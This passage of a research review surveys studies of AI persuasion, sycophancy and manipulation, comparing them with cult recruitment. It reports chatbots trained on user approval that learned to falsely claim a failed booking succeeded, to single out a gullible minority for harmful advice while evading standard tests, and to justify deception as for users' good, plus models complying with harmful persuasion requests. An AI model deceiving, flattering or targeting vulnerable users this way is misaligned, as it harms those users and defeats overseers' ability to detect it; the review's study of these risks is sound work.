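1. The user voices an opinion. Someone who is 60 per cent sure that vaccines are dangerous says so 60 per cent of the time and says the opposite otherwise.
2. The chatbot finds two pieces of evidence, such as that day's headlines. Each has a 60 per cent chance of pointing towards the truth and a 40 per cent chance of pointing away from it.
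3. The chatbot chooses what to report. An impartial reply gives one of the two pieces at random. A sycophantic reply gives whatever best supports the opinion the user has just voiced, and the chatbot makes it up if necessary.
4. The user revises their belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence.

Each report is as informative as one bead from the harder jar in the beads task, so it multiplies the odds by 1.5. To become 99 per cent sure of something, the user needs to hear 12 more reports for it than against it. When a user becomes that sure of a falsehood, Chandra and colleagues call it a catastrophic spiral. With an impartial chatbot, fewer than one user in 100 would spiral in this way, and only through bad luck.

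Sycophancy creates a feedback loop. If a user happens to voice a doubt about vaccines, the chatbot supports it, which makes the user more likely to voice it again. Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each level of sycophancy. Catastrophic spirals became significantly more common even when only 10 per cent of replies were sycophantic. When every reply was sycophantic, half the simulated users became almost certain of the falsehood and the other half became almost certain of the truth, depending on which opinion they had happened to voice first.

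A chatbot that made up evidence at random also misled users, but less often than one that made up evidence to please them. Random errors can support either side, whatever the user believes, so they don't consistently reinforce the user's mistakes.

Forcing the chatbot to tell the truth helped, but it didn't solve the problem. When the chatbot has two pieces of evidence to choose from, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one supports the false belief. A chatbot that always flatters can therefore give a convinced user true evidence for that belief 64 per cent of the time, so most of what the user hears is misleading. An impartial chatbot would give such evidence 40 per cent of the time.

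Chandra and colleagues also modelled users who know the chatbot may be flattering them and try to work out how often. These users did much better, but they were still misled more often than users of an impartial chatbot when 10 to 50 per cent of replies were sycophantic. When the share was higher, they increasingly noticed the flattery and discounted the replies. Truthful flattery misled them more than invented evidence did, probably because it is harder to detect.

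Real people may not discount flattery so readily. Eugene Torres, an accountant who came to believe he was trapped in a false universe, eventually suspected his chatbot was being sycophantic but kept spiralling.

The unwarned users in the model reason perfectly, but they falsely assume that the chatbot chooses its evidence at random, and they never reconsider. They also hear from nobody but the chatbot. A sceptical relative, for example, would weaken the loop by giving them evidence that didn't depend on what they had just said.

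The results also depend on what users believe at the start. Few people think it as likely as not that they are living in a false universe. Someone who gave the idea one chance in 1,000 would need a lead of 29 reports to become 99 per cent sure of it. They would also nearly always voice the sensible opinion, so a sycophantic chatbot would usually push them towards the truth. In this model, flattery is dangerous mainly to people who already half-believe something false. But real people also raise ideas out of curiosity or fear, and a chatbot that supports every "what if" could start a spiral that would be very unlikely in the model.

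In this model, even users who aren't credulous can spiral, but credulity would make a spiral more likely. Suppose a user counts every report twice. A lead of six reports is then enough for 99 per cent certainty, and even an impartial chatbot would leave about 9 per cent of such users almost certain of a falsehood. People who jump to conclusions might therefore be at greater risk.

### The amplification spiral

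In *Characterizing the spiral* (2026), the clinical researchers Augustin, Pollak and Morrin propose a looser model that covers more of what chatbots do. They suggest that three chatbot behaviours combine to produce an "amplification spiral", a phrase they took from people who had been through one. Chatbots copy the user's words and sentence patterns, which may build rapport. They elaborate on the user's own ideas and history, which the researchers call hyperpersonalised generation. They are also sycophantic, so they don't challenge what the user believes.

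Augustin and colleagues describe a case from news reports in which a man asked ChatGPT to check a Chinese food receipt for hidden messages. ChatGPT praised his eye and agreed that the receipt needed a full analysis. It then claimed to find references to his mother, his ex-girlfriend, intelligence agencies and a demonic sigil. Agreement alone would have left him with a vague suspicion, but the chatbot supplied details from his own life.

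This kind of elaboration might explain how people reach beliefs they would once have thought absurd. Chandra and colleagues' chatbot only supplies evidence on one fixed question. A real chatbot can suggest a slightly stranger idea each time, and the user may find each one plausible given the last. Colin's year with his meditation group was similar, except that his commitments grew as well as his beliefs.

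*Technological folie à deux* takes its name from a psychiatric term for two people who share and reinforce a delusion. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026) tested part of this feedback in 300 simulated conversations about a worrying event at work. One copy of an OpenAI model played a user with some level of paranoia, and another played a chatbot with one of six personalities, from inquisitive to paranoia-reinforcing. Each side's paranoia increased the other's. This shows that a loop can form between two programs. It doesn't show how often one forms between a person and a chatbot, because software played both parts and the researchers instructed some of the chatbots to encourage paranoia.

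Dohnány and colleagues expect some people to be at greater risk, including those with psychosis, who tend to jump to conclusions. They also mention social anxiety, which may lead people to prefer a companion that can't reject them, and isolation, which leaves people with nobody to question their ideas. Isolation and anxiety could affect even someone who reasons well.

Augustin and colleagues distinguish between chatbots that worsen an existing illness and chatbots that trigger new delusions in previously healthy people. They think reasoning biases linked to psychosis matter mainly in the first case. For the second, they think cults and conspiracy theories are a closer comparison, because nobody around the person disagrees. That fits Asch's finding that a single dissenter greatly reduces conformity. But unlike a cult, which has a doctrine before the recruit arrives, a chatbot has no delusion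 to pass on and instead helps the user build one.

The amplification spiral is still a hypothesis. Augustin and colleagues acknowledge that no reported case has established that a chatbot caused a delusion, and that their model doesn't explain why so few users are affected. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (2026) describes it as equally plausible that people who are already vulnerable use chatbots intensively, which makes their condition worse. The beads-task study of Hare Krishna devotees likewise couldn't show which came first.

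### Predictions that data could test

These ideas predict different things about who will be affected and what will help, so researchers can test them separately.

| Idea | Prediction | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Herley on costs | As AI makes follow-up cheaper, scammers use more plausible openings and win money from more sceptical and poorer people | The openings and the victims stay the same |
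| Barnes on time | Months with one AI system change people's views much more than a single conversation | Long-term users change no more than people who talk to it once |
| Mercier on vigilance | People resist claims that conflict with firm beliefs, and seldom act on the false ones they accept | Chatbots often lead people to make costly decisions against their earlier beliefs |
| Chandra and colleagues on flattery | Flattery makes people surer of falsehoods even when every statement is true | Truthful flattery has no more effect than truthful, impartial replies |
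| Chandra and colleagues on feedback | Users of the same chatbot end up with different beliefs, depending on where they started | They converge on one doctrine |
| Augustin and colleagues on combined habits | Flattery does more harm when the chatbot also copies the user's language and builds on their ideas | Removing those two habits makes no difference |

As with cult recruits, researchers would need to measure credulity before and after, here among people who use the same chatbot for the same number of hours. If credulity is the main cause, it should still predict which of them develop false beliefs. If the feedback loop is the main cause, then hours of use, the chatbot's level of flattery and the lack of anyone else to talk to should predict false beliefs better than credulity does.

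## Controlled trials of AI persuasion: what moves people, and which people

Most trials of AI persuasion follow a similar design. People rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, chat with an AI by text for about ten minutes, then rate the statement again. A randomly assigned control group chats about something neutral instead. Researchers compare the two groups' final ratings to measure how many points the chatbot's argument moved people. Unlike Barker's workshop guests, these participants don't choose which conversation they have.

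### Facts, true and false

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 AI models on 76,977 UK adults, across 707 political issues. The average version moved people 9.4 points towards the position it argued for. Conversations were 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. When the researchers contacted some participants again a month later, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect remained.

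The researchers randomly varied the models' instructions. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Of the strategies tested, deep canvassing, in which the persuader asks about someone's experiences and listens without judging, most resembled the attention that Unification Church hosts gave their guests. It did worse than the instruction just to be persuasive.

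The more checkable claims a chatbot made, the more it persuaded people, by about 0.3 points per claim. But the most persuasive versions were less accurate. When told to use facts, one version of OpenAI's GPT-4o made accurate claims 62 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people 15.9 points and make about 22 claims per conversation, 30 per cent of them inaccurate.

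The researchers also trained a second program to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would change a person's mind most, and had the chatbot send that one. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, matching the effect of a much larger commercial model. Ordinary training on approval selects for replies that people like, which may not be the ones that change their minds.

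The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make up evidence, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, one of the researchers, told Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. Models apparently make false claims because they run short of true ones when pushed to produce more facts.

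Rand also worked on trials during real elections. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), chatbots argued for one of the two leading candidates in the United States, Canada and Poland. A chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, and chatbots in Canada and Poland moved opposition voters by around ten points. These effects were larger than political advertising usually has, and about a third of the effect remained more than a month later.

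Nature Asia (2025) points out that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so these conversations were very different from a supper where the hosts conceal which church they belong to. A chatbot can therefore change people's minds without hiding its aim, and a large effect in a trial is not by itself a sign of manipulation.

### Chatbots against human persuaders

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found almost no difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans. AI was more persuasive by 0.02 standard deviations, but the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05 in favour of humans to 0.09 in favour of AI. An earlier review of 121 experiments, summarised in *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?*, also found no difference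 in effects on attitudes or behaviour, though AI was worse at changing people's intentions.

These averages describe older systems, since Hölbling and colleagues stopped searching for studies in May 2025. Of their 12 comparisons, seven used a single written message and five used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which are now several generations old. When they adjusted for model, format and topic together, conversations appeared much more persuasive than single messages. But this analysis estimated five effects from only 12 results and found GPT-3 more persuasive than GPT-4, so it is a poor guide to which of these factors matter.

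Newer models are more persuasive than people, at least in text. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports four experiments with 6,923 participants, who did not know whether a person or an AI was writing to them. The human persuaders included four world champion debaters. Most of the groups of skilled persuaders competed for a top prize of £1,000, and the debaters chose the issues and researched them in advance.

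| Human persuaders | Points they moved people | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Online workers picked at random | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI wrote about 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. It made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37. People's ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned dropped by about 12 points, while their ratings of how far they felt understood dropped by seven. This is fairly good evidence that the AI persuaded people mostly through the information it gave them, but it isn't conclusive,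 because the slower AI was also less pleasant to talk to.

Participants could not tell when the information was wrong. The share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether they felt their partner had lied. Mercier's argument that people are hard to fool depends on people comparing claims with what they already know, which is difficult when they get 37 claims in 14 minutes and most are new to them.

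Among participants who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. Nobody had resumed the argument with them in the meantime, whereas Nichiren Shoshu members kept visiting the newcomers they had recruited.

### From opinions to actions

The last of the four experiments measured whether people would act, as recruiters need them to. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give some of it to Save the Children. Compared with participants who had chatted about something else, those who had talked to an AI gave about 21 pence more, and those who had talked to professional fundraisers gave about 7 pence more. Neither effect was detectable when participants received a new bonus several months later.

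Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 adults in the UK to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

Giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to change their opinions but the worst of eight ways to get their signatures, though it still raised the signing rate by 16 points. Commitment escalation, a version of the foot-in-the-door technique, raised it by about 21 points, and a chatbot free to combine all the methods raised it the most, by about 24. These differences are modest, and no single technique seems to have been essential.

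Chatbot versions that were better at changing opinions were not consistently better at getting signatures. The researchers stress this result, but it rests on few comparisons. The second experiment tested only eight methods, so its correlation of 0.18 is compatible with anything from a strong negative relationship to a strong positive one.

They also found that the chatbot changed opinions mainly among people who did not already support the petition, but got extra signatures mainly from existing supporters. That resembles McIlwain's finding that people approaching Eastern movements already held Eastern beliefs. A recruiter, human or artificial, may gain more by getting sympathisers to act than by converting sceptics. Signing a petition takes very little effort, though, and the people most willing to do it may not be the most willing to give up a job.

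### Hidden aims and conspiracy theories

Some trials come closer to manipulation as this report defines it. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour et al., 2025), 233 people discussed invented financial and emotional problems with one of three assistants. One was designed to help, one had a hidden aim of steering users towards a harmful option, and one had the same aim and a set of psychological tactics to use.

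| Share who moved towards the harmful option | Financial decisions | Emotional decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful assistant | 35.8% | 12.8% |
| Hidden aim | 62.3% | 42.3% |
| Hidden aim and tactics | 59.6% | 41.5% |

Adding the tactics did not increase the effect, perhaps because the model could already influence people without them once it was given a reason to. No group talked to an assistant that openly recommended the harmful option, so we can't tell from this trial how much of the effect came from hiding the aim.

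*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger programme at Google DeepMind, with nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro involving 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The studies covered public policy, finance and health. The researchers gave Gemini a hidden aim and told it either to use particular manipulative tactics or to pursue the aim without deceiving anyone. A comparison group read cards with one-sided information. Afterwards, participants could commit to an action and put money towards it.

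Gemini changed both beliefs and behaviour, by amounts that varied with the subject and the country. It was not consistently more successful when it used manipulative tactics more often, which agrees with Sabour's result. The cards are an imperfect comparison, because conversation persuades people better than static text even without manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive efficacy" because it counts every change of mind, whether good arguments or tricks produced it.

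Chatbots can argue both for and against false claims. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed, then had GPT-4 Turbo argue against it. Belief fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the change lasted at least two months. In *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, Jones and Bergen (2024) note one proposed reason, that the model could respond to obscure versions of these theories that would have stumped most people.

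In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned each person to a chatbot that argued for or against it.

| Chatbot | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
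| Ordinary GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

GPT-5.2 was the exception. It usually argued against the theory even when told to support it, and belief fell by 14 points.

One participant was 49 per cent sure that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour. After GPT-4o supplied invented evidence, the participant was 99 per cent sure and wrote that people needed to stand up to those in power. A second conversation corrected the false claims, and confidence fell to 10 per cent. The change took under an hour, and a belief abandoned so quickly hardly counts as a conversion.

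Very large changes were more common when the chatbot argued against people's conspiracy theories. In the first experiment, 16 per cent of people moved at least 40 points in that case, compared with 7 per cent when it argued in favour. In an experiment where people drafted social media posts, the chatbots that promoted conspiracy theories made people only slightly more willing, if at all, to share posts supporting those theories. People may hesitate to publicly support a belief they have only just acquired.

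The version that had to be accurate still raised belief by 4.6 points, although only about 6 per cent of its checked claims were clearly false. It could choose true facts that looked suspicious and leave out their context. This supports the prediction of Chandra and colleagues' model that a selection of true evidence can mislead people. But the trial does not test the feedback loop, because the chatbot was following instructions to promote a theory and not adapting to what the user said.

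Everyone in these experiments was undecided at the start. In Chandra's model, undecided people are at particular risk, but the trial provides little evidence about people who find the idea absurd.

### Flattery and companionship

In the first two conspiracy experiments, people thought the chatbot that supported their theory was more collaborative and made stronger arguments than the one that opposed it. They had picked theories they found partly credible, so the supportive chatbot was also agreeing with them.

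Cheng and colleagues (2025) directly tested the effects of a chatbot's agreement in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. In two experiments, 1,604 people considered a quarrel and received either flattering or less flattering replies. Some discussed a quarrel from their own lives with a live chatbot. Flattery made people surer that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the flattering replies as better, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. These effects remained after the researchers controlled for demographics and familiarity with AI.

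This fits the old research on ingratiation in one respect, since flatterers become better liked, but the chatbot wasn't asking for anything. It changed people's judgement by supporting a view they already held, and it made them a little less likely to approach someone who might have disagreed with them. "Dependence" in the title overstates the finding, because saying you would use a chatbot again is very different from being unable to stop.

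In a longer trial, researchers at MIT and OpenAI studied attachment to chatbots (Fang et al., 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Participants were randomly assigned to use text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to talk about personal matters, impersonal matters or whatever they liked.

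The voices at first seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text, but the advantage shrank among heavy users. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones did but less emotionally dependent. People who used the chatbot more were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people. People who trusted it more tended to become more dependent, and those who formed attachments easily tended to be lonelier.

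The finding about heavy use has had the most attention, but the trial didn't randomly assign how long people talked, so lonely people may have talked more. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so it can't show whether four weeks with ChatGPT made people lonelier than they would otherwise have been. It does suggest that small changes in a chatbot's manner have modest and rather inconsistent effects on how attached people become.

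### Why personalisation adds so little, usually

Recruiters learn about a guest and adjust their approach, but personalisation made AI only slightly more persuasive in the trial on 707 issues. Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models a participant's opinion and reasons, and trained others on age, gender, politics and similar details. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average and never more than one point, in conversations that typically moved people about nine points. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found that messages fitted to the reader were not clearly better than a generic one.

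Other trials have found much larger effects. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* describes debates in which the model sometimes received personal details about its opponent. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, report that in these debates GPT-4 with those details had 81 per cent higher odds of persuading someone than a human debater without them. If the two had otherwise been evenly matched, GPT-4 would have won about 64 debates in 100 instead of 50.

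But that comparison changes both the debater and the information the debater has. A fairer test compares GPT-4 with personal details to GPT-4 without them. According to Hölbling and colleagues' list of studies, each comparison with humans in that experiment involved only 300 people, whereas the trial that found 0.43 points had tens of thousands. Small experiments can miss small effects and tend to exaggerate the effects they do find.

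Dalmiere and colleagues chose ten issues on which people in those debates had changed their minds most. They had GPT-4 write texts tailored to each reader's profile and tested these, along with texts from specially trained models, on 835 people. GPT-4's personalised texts were no more persuasive than neutral ones. Participants read the texts rather than debating, so this result doesn't directly contradict the earlier one.

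The format probably explains some of the disagreement. In a conversation, people tell the chatbot what they object to, and it can answer them even without knowing their age, so a profile adds little. A chatbot that sends a single message can't adjust in this way. Dalmiere and colleagues cite four studies with 1,788 people in which ChatGPT's messages about exercise, the environment and charity worked better when they matched the reader's preferences. But format can't be the whole explanation, because Argyle's generic messages did about as well as tailored ones.

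Personalisation also helps only if different people respond to different arguments. On many political questions, the same good argument may work best on nearly everyone. Taste may vary more in advertising, but even there the gains are uncertain. In *LLM-Generated Ads*, Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025) matched adverts to readers' personalities and found that people chose the AI's version over a human expert's 51 per cent of the time. When the adverts used general appeals such as authority or popularity, the figure was 59 per cent.

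The kind of information a chatbot has about a person might matter more than the amount. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) had 24 people argue with a chatbot while wearing a virtual reality headset that measured their heart rate and pupils. In some conversations, the chatbot secretly received these measurements. People moved towards its position in 53 per cent of conversations when it had the measurements and 26 per cent when it did not. The study is tiny, and the chatbot that received the data was also told to work out the person's mood and adapt its tone, so those instructions may explain part of the difference.

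None of these experiments gave a chatbot the information it could learn from someone confiding in it for months. The small effects in the large trials are good evidence that a few personal details don't make political messages irresistible, but much weaker evidence about the amplification spiral that Augustin and colleagues proposed.

### Who changed their minds

Several trials compared different kinds of participants, though not always in the same way.

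| Trial | Who responded more | Where there was little or no difference |
|---|---|---|
| Costello and colleagues, conspiracy theories | People who trusted AI, people who used it less often and, slightly, the less educated | Age, race, politics, religiosity |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 707 issues | People who disagreed at the start | |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, petitions | Non-supporters changed their opinions; supporters signed | |
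| *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* | AI's lead over humans was larger among opponents and people who knew less about the issue | Most of the other traits tested |
| Fang and colleagues, four weeks of use | People who trusted the chatbot became more dependent | |

Opponents moved further than supporters partly because they had more room to move. On a 100-point scale, someone who starts at 90 can rise only 10 points, while someone who starts at 20 can rise 80. But some opponents did change sides. In the trials that compared AI with human experts, 48 per cent of people who initially opposed a policy supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a person.

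Costello and colleagues give the most detailed picture of who is persuaded. They estimated how far apart similar people's belief in a conspiracy theory would end up if a chatbot argued for it to some and against it to others. The gap was about 18 points among the quarter of people who were hardest to move and 39 points among the quarter who were easiest. Trust in AI was among the strongest predictors of the gap's size. Someone who trusted AI more than about five in six participants did had a gap about 5 points wider than the average person's.

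However, people who trusted AI were quicker to believe a false theory when the chatbot promoted it and quicker to give one up when the chatbot argued against it. This is closer to trusting a particular adviser than to credulity in the usual sense, and how well it serves someone depends on the adviser.

Frequent users were harder to persuade, perhaps because they had seen more of AI's mistakes. If so, the heaviest users are not necessarily the easiest to persuade. But the trial did not establish why they resisted, and the result may not apply to people who confide in a chatbot every night, since presumably not all of the trial's heavy users did.

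Trust can also change with what people learn about the speaker. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT tried to correct misconceptions about economics in three short replies and was less persuasive when people had reason to think it was politically biased. That supports Mercier's view that people consider a speaker's motives. It also suggests why a chatbot might be more persuasive when its sponsor is hidden.

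These results give little support to the idea that some people are generally gullible and can be led by any persuader. Education made a small difference, and Costello detected none for age or politics. But none of the results concerns jumping to conclusions, so they can't show whether people who decide on little evidence are at greater risk. They also don't compare people who have just lost a job or a parent with people who haven't, so they can't test the other popular explanation of cult recruitment. The participants were mostly paid volunteers answering surveys, and people in crisis may not sign up for those.

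### Bonds and arguments

Most field researchers concluded that friendships with members did more than arguments to bring people into cults. In the AI trials, facts and arguments seem to account for nearly all of the persuasion. Both findings can be right, because the two kinds of research measured different things.

Field researchers counted people who joined, while most of the trials measured opinions. When the outcome was signing a petition, facts no longer worked better than other approaches, and the people who responded were those who already agreed. Galanter similarly found that guests who joined and guests who dropped out late did not differ in how much they believed the creed. Information may work well for changing someone's opinion of a policy but poorly for getting them to move house.

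The trials were also very unlikely to detect a bond, because participants spent only a few minutes with a persuader they had never met, whether AI or human. The researchers who compared AI with debaters and canvassers acknowledge that it might not be more persuasive than people the audience already knows and trusts.

Some evidence suggests that warmth adds little to persuasion, at least in brief conversations. Deep canvassing did worse than a plain instruction to persuade. Human persuaders who relied on stories, shared values or careful listening did no better than those who relied on facts. So a friendly manner is probably not enough to explain recruitment, and being pleasant for ten minutes may not make a chatbot much more persuasive. An emotional bond takes longer to form and gives the person something to lose.

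The persuasion trials ended before anyone could become attached to the chatbot, and the companionship trial, which lasted long enough for some attachment to develop, did not have the chatbot argue for anything. To find out whether bonds matter when the persuader is an AI, researchers would have to randomly assign people a warm or a businesslike chatbot, wait some months, and then have it recommend giving up money, time or a friendship. Ethics review boards would allow only small sacrifices, which would rule out persuading participants to leave their careers.

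## Tests of whether AI systems adopt these tactics or single out susceptible users

In most persuasion trials, researchers told the AI what to argue for, so those trials can't show whether a chatbot would flatter, pressure or single out a user without such an instruction. A chatbot might do these things because someone instructed it to, because training rewarded it, or because it imitates the human writing it learned from. The cause matters because a company can delete an instruction in minutes, but behavior learned in training is harder to remove.

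### Training a chatbot on its users' approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when a company trains a chatbot on its users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They started with Llama 3 8B, a small model already trained to behave safely, and had it talk to simulated users. In most settings, another copy of the model played the user and rated the replies. The researchers then trained the chatbot on those ratings and repeated the process until the ratings stopped improving.

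In one setting, the chatbot tried to book tickets with a faulty tool. Users gave poor ratings when it admitted the failure, so it learned to tell them the booking had gone through. In another, it acted as a therapist for people who badly wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and who approved when it encouraged them. It learned to do so within a few rounds of training.

Most people in therapy presumably don't reward bad advice, so the researchers then had only a small share of users do so. Another AI wrote a background for each user, describing this minority as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot and everyone else as independent. Even when the minority was just 2 per cent of users, the chatbot learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful plans, while it gave everyone else sensible advice.

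The chatbot still singled out the minority when their backgrounds didn't mention gullibility, presumably because any detail associated with approval could serve as a signal. It also had a reason to be selective regardless of the resources a conversation took, because bad advice to an independent user earned a thumbs down.

Average scores hid the problem partly because the minority was so small. If a chatbot gives harmful advice to only 2 per cent of users, a reviewer who reads 1,000 random conversations will find about 20 bad ones. But standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity often missed the change even when every simulated user had rewarded bad advice. Those tests use general questions, while the chatbot had learned to misbehave in particular situations with particular people. Mixing safety examples into the training improved its test scores but did little to reduce the harmful advice.

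The researchers also had another AI remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking setting the chatbot lied less and instead began to talk users out of their trips, which is harder to detect. When the researchers let the therapist chatbot write out its reasoning, it almost always justified harmful advice as being for the user's own good, and quite often justified deception in the same way, although a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer. The Unification Church used the phrase "heavenly deception" to justify deception in a similar way.

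This is strong evidence that training on approval can teach a chatbot to treat some users differently if those users reward harmful advice and something in their messages identifies them. The experiment can't show how often real training meets those conditions, because the researchers designed the users to meet them. The conversations were also only one or two exchanges long. Training over as many as ten steps was unstable and did not make the chatbot noticeably worse, so the experiment did not show a chatbot learning to win a user over gradually.

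### What real people reward

Later work with real people supports part of this. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, trained a similar small model on ratings that people in 75 countries had given to chatbot replies in 2023. Two years later, 530 of those people talked to four versions of the chatbot without knowing which was which. They scored the two versions trained on the ratings about five points higher out of 100 than the original. Those two versions also flattered users more, by half a point on a ten-point scale, and acted more like a friend, by about 0.6 points.

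People gave higher scores to flattering replies, but they rewarded specific, concrete replies about twice as strongly. On these figures, the extra flattery would account for only about one of the five points. Approval from real people seems to push a chatbot towards flattery, but much less strongly than the simulated users pushed their chatbots towards harm.

Training on each person's own ratings added only about 1.5 points to what the model gained from everyone's ratings together. This is some evidence that chatbots will not quickly learn a separate way of winning over each individual, but the figure is an average and could again hide a few people whom the model treated very differently.

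In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, a minority's ratings mainly changed how the chatbot treated that minority, but a minority's ratings can also affect everyone else. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) found that a small amount of malicious feedback from ordinary users could make a model spread false claims.

### Chatbots under orders

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Can be a Dangerous Persuader*, tested what chatbots do when told to persuade. They gave eight models 472 tasks with harmful aims, such as selling a dubious financial plan. A model that didn't refuse had up to 15 turns to persuade a target played by GPT-4o. Another AI scored the persuader's use of each of 15 unethical strategies from 0 (absent) to 2 (clearly present).

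One of the strategies was "Exploitative Cult Tactics", which the researchers defined as love-bombing followed by isolation, control of information, loss of sleep and emotional manipulation. They listed social isolation and creating dependency as separate strategies. Most models relied mainly on false information and emotional appeals, and cult tactics were one of the two strategies they used least. This may reflect the test more than the models, because a chatbot can't keep someone awake in 15 short turns, and isolating people from their friends takes longer than lying to them. The scorer might also have counted some cult tactics under other strategies.

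Mistral 7B accepted most of the harmful tasks, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused most of them but used many unethical strategies in those it accepted. The researchers scored each model only on the tasks it accepted, so Claude's score came from a smaller and possibly unusual set.

Four of the models were also tested with and without a description of the target's weaknesses. All four used unethical strategies more when they had the description, even on tasks with harmless aims. On those tasks, Claude's score for emotional appeals rose from 1.29 to 1.77 and its score for guilt-tripping from 0.70 to 1.28. GPT-4o also adjusted to the kind of weakness. On harmful tasks, its score for emotional appeals was 1.80 with emotionally sensitive targets and 1.12 with resilient ones.

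However, the instructions listed the strategies and told the persuader to exploit the target's weaknesses. The models could therefore tailor their tactics on request, which would help a scammer, but the test can't show that they would look for weaknesses without being told to.

The research organisation FAR.AI has tested whether models will try to persuade people towards harmful ends. In *It's the Thought that Counts*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) counted a message as an attempt if it appeared to aim at shaping someone's beliefs or actions, whether or not it worked. Their 600 topics ranged from harmless facts to recruitment for terrorist groups. They measured attempts rather than success because it would be unethical to try to talk real people into crimes, and because they did not trust simulated people to change their minds realistically.

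Kowal and colleagues' *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* reported in August 2025 that even Claude Opus 4, one of the more cautious models, attempted persuasion in about 30 per cent of clearly harmful cases. FAR.AI told the companies about the results, and newer versions from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google then made far fewer attempts, according to its article *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*.

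The improvement did not last at Google. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, February 2026), which has the latest results, found that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never tried to persuade people towards clearly harmful acts. Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every request, including ones about mass murder and child sexual abuse, compared with 35 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro's compliance rate was about 90 per cent when it did little reasoning before answering and about 25 per cent when it did a lot. The amount of reasoning made no difference to the rates for GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5.

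The results for conspiracy theories may be more relevant to cults than those for extreme crimes, because cult recruiters seldom begin by proposing a crime. A model that refuses to recruit for terrorists might still write a cult's friendly invitation to a free dinner. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 refused only 15 to 20 per cent of requests to promote conspiracy theories or to persuade people to weaken human control of AI.

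### How chatbots treat troubled users

Other researchers have tested chatbots without telling them to persuade anyone. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play 30 troubled users, each with one of five vulnerabilities, such as depression or mania, and one of six aims, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot. Each of nine chatbots talked to every user three times, for a total of 810 conversations of up to ten turns.

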